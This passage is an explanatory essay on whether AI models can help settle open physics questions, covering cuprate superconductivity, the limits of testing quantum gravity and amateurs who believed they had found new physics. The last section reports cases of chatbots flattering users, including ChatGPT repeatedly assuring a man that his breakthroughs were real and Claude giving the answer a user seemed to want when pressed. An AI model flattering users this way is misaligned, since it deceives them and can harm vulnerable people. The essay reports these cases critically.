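In some fields, researchers have measurements but disagree about what they mean. Cuprates, a family of copper-oxide materials, conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists discovered this in 1986 and still have not agreed on why.

Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Expert evaluation of LLM world models*, tested whether models could answer questions about this literature as an expert would. Specialists assembled 1,726 papers covering the history of the field and wrote 67 questions that required a deep understanding of it. They graded six AI systems' answers for balance, completeness, conciseness and supporting evidence. The two systems that drew on the selected papers did best, particularly on completeness and supporting evidence, though all six had serious shortcomings. The study first appeared in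 2025, so it does not describe current models.

The specialists had already done some of the judging by deciding which papers deserved attention. A system searching the open web would have to make that decision itself.

Even a perfectly balanced answer would only describe the disagreement. An older dispute about cuprates shows what it can take to end one. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and in most superconductors the quantum wave of a pair has the same sign in every direction. Researchers could not agree whether the sign in cuprates reversed between perpendicular directions. In 1994 Chang Tsuei, John Kirtley and colleagues at IBM made a cuprate ring that crossed three crystals set at different angles. An ordinary superconducting ring traps magnetic flux only in whole multiples of h/2e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. If the sign reversed, this ring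 would instead trap

Φ = (k + ½) h/2e

where k is a whole number. The team measured half a unit, which was strong evidence that the sign reversed. A model reading the literature in 1992 could have summarised both sides and perhaps proposed the ring, but someone still had to build it.

### Quantum gravity without experiments

No comparable experiment is in sight for quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. The two should become equally important at about the Planck energy:

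E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

Here ħ is h/2π, c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, reaches 13,600 GeV, which is below the Planck energy by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A ring's maximum energy grows in proportion to its size if the magnets stay the same. The collider is 27 km around, so a version that reached the Planck energy would be about 2,600 light years around.

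Precise measurements at low energy are not a practical alternative. Quantum effects should change the gravitational pull between two objects a distance r apart by a fraction of roughly (ℓ/r)², where ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. At a twentieth of a millimetre, about the shortest distance at which physicists have tested Newton's law of gravity well, this is one part in 10⁶¹. Even detecting such a change would do little to show which theory is right, because theories that reduce to Einstein's at long distances predict nearly the same change.

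Physicists therefore rely mostly on consistency. String theory and loop quantum gravity, two of the main candidates for a quantum theory of gravity, both reproduce a formula for the entropy of certain black holes, although loop quantum gravity has to adjust a constant to do so. Nobody has measured that entropy, so the agreement shows only that both theories fit with other theoretical work. String theory alone may allow 10⁵⁰⁰ or more versions of the laws of physics.

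A model that calculates faster can rule out inconsistent proposals, but it can also produce new ones. Another Huxiu article, *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), reports that a researcher used GPT-6 Astra to develop a quantum gravity proposal that neither an experiment nor a machine can verify. A theorist working without AI would also be unable to verify such a proposal.

Measurement could still help in limited ways. Physicists have proposed testing whether gravity can entangle two tiny objects, which means linking their quantum states. A positive result would be evidence that gravity is quantum, but wouldn't show which theory is right. A model might also find a testable prediction that people have overlooked, or evidence in existing data, as measurements of Mercury's orbit contained evidence for general relativity long before Einstein proposed it.

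### Amateurs who thought they had found new physics

Unlike professional physicists, an amateur working with a chatbot may not know when a theory lacks a test. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on a man in Wisconsin who had asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT encouraged him and told him the theory was sound. He became convinced he had made a breakthrough, and was later treated in hospital for mania.

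The New York Times described another case the following month. Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto, began by asking ChatGPT about pi. Over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption and power a levitation beam. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether the ideas were real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

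He was right to look for a check, but every answer came from the system that had encouraged him, in a conversation already full of its praise. He finally described the idea to Gemini, without the earlier conversation, and its reply put the chance that the idea was true close to zero. Both men were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made the model too flattering.

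Schwartz noticed a similar tendency in Claude, which gave him the answer he seemed to want if he pressed it for long enough. His training protected him, as did checks that did not depend on Claude's answers, including a simulation and known results in simpler cases. Parisi and Zamponi likewise knew a and b to five decimal places before they asked for a proof. A levitation beam is even easier to check, because one can see whether it lifts something.

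Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal expertise in mathematics have prompted agents to solve open problems. In the example they cite, the result was a counterexample to a conjecture about a special kind of prime, and others can check it by calculation.
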